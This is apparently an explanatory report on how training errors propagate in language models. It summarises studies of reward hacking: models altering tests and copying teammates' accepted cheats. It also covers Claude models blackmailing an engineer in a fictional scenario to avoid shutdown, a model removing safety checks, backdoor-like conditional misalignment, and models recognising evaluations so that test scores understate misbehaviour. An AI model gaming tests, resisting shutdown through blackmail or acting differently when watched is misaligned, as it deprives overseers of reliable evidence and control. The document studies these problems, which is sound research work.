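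A reward for sounding nerdy was part of the reason OpenAI's training produced more mentions of goblins and gremlins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, the reward tended to give higher scores to those that mentioned either creature in 76 per cent of the datasets the company checked. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

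OpenAI also uses answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. It found many references to goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had removed the reward and begun filtering its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

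This is unusually direct evidence of an error moving between stages, although OpenAI did not measure the examples' effect by training a second GPT-5.5 without them. A developer who corrects a reward also has to find the data that the old reward already influenced.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A flawed reward can also teach a model to cheat, which is more serious than a verbal habit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming tasks. One had a weak grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80 per cent of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

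The researchers then tested both copies for deception outside those tasks. The cheating copy was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. It was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating did worse on all three tests.

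Because the two o3-mini copies differed mainly in their grader, the comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating changed the model's behaviour outside programming. But every model scored 0 per cent on the paper's main test for misalignment. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the damage was confined to programming.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025, after studying reward hacking in environments the company used to train its own models. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers found that reward hacking led to misbehaviour on safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed or even wanted. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that studies of closed models are hard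 to reproduce because companies publish few training details.

A model trained on examples of cheating can learn to cheat. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by asking for the cheating in the training prompts, so that the model learns to follow instructions instead. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed only the test shown in the prompt. The model later cheated less on ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly when the training prompts had asked for such programs than when they had not. With two of the four wordings of the request, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

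The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Wichers and colleagues also used fixed examples, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model finds cheats for itself.

Inoculation and other remedies can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted misaligned answers. Some prompts told the model to format its answer as Python code, which made those prompts resemble the insecure code examples.

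| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, plain prompt | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers could still misbehave on code-like prompts. After inoculation prompting, a prompt that resembled the inoculating instruction could trigger misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite. This effect was weaker but persisted when the model trained on its own answers or on written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies potentially useful because they reduce how often the triggers work, but after such a remedy, a clean result on the usual test is weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

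### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up cheating from each other's work without further training. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments, recording the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code just to pass a test and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

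| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

A cheat in the team's record shows other agents how to cheat, and they seem to take the word "accepted" as permission. Vaid tested the effect of permission separately by telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. With no example to copy, 30 of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message.

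Catching a cheat after the system had accepted it only partly stopped agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent without the note. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

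The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within a single conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 per cent of the others. No agent cheated on the second problem. The model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

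The models' parameters never changed, so these cheats could spread only through what the agents read. They could have a more lasting effect if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work, as happened with the goblins. Vaid leaves open whether they would.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had a different problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, which gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

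| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better reasons for the action | 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. These examples looked much less like the test than the scenarios did, but they were as effective as the largest set of scenarios and used only a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers also mattered. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

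Training on scenarios similar to those in the test lowered the test score but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The model trained on advice did best in an audit of overall misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

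Good training can also carry over from one stage to the next. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

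### When a model suspects a test

A test of behaviour is a good proxy only if the model behaves the same way in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tempting situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of test runs, the test will show a rate of 0.5 per cent. If it is rarely suspicious in ordinary use, the true rate will be close to 5 per cent. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a laboratory test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training.

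Developers cannot correct for this simply by counting how often a model mentions being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated and adds that the model does not always express this awareness. OpenAI lists the same problem as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. The testing organisation Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in that model but concluded that they "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to Transformer.

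If a model suspects that it is being tested, a low score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the developer needs other evidence, such as monitoring of the released model. Suspicion does not prove that the model would behave worse in use, since it might behave well in both settings.

### How much the errors add up

None of these studies measures how much value a model loses over its whole training. To measure that, a developer would have to train four versions of a model: one with a flawed reward, one with flawed fine-tuning data, one with both and one with neither. Suppose users rated the version with neither fault at 80, the one with the flawed reward at 75 and the one with the flawed data at 76. If the losses added up, the version with both would score 71. A score of 60 would mean that the faults made each other worse, and a score of 75 would mean that the flawed data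 did no damage beyond what the flawed reward had done alone.

OpenAI suspects that its changes to GPT-4o did harm in combination, but it has not published a comparison of this kind. The mathematics of chained proxies cannot show whether the combination was harmful, because errors at different stages may reinforce each other or cancel out.

The comparison of the two o3-mini copies comes closer, since it shows how changing one grader affects behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also put four versions of a model, each with different early training, through the same reinforcement learning, which shows whether an early difference lasts. But both experiments measured the result with further tests and did not observe how well the models served their users.
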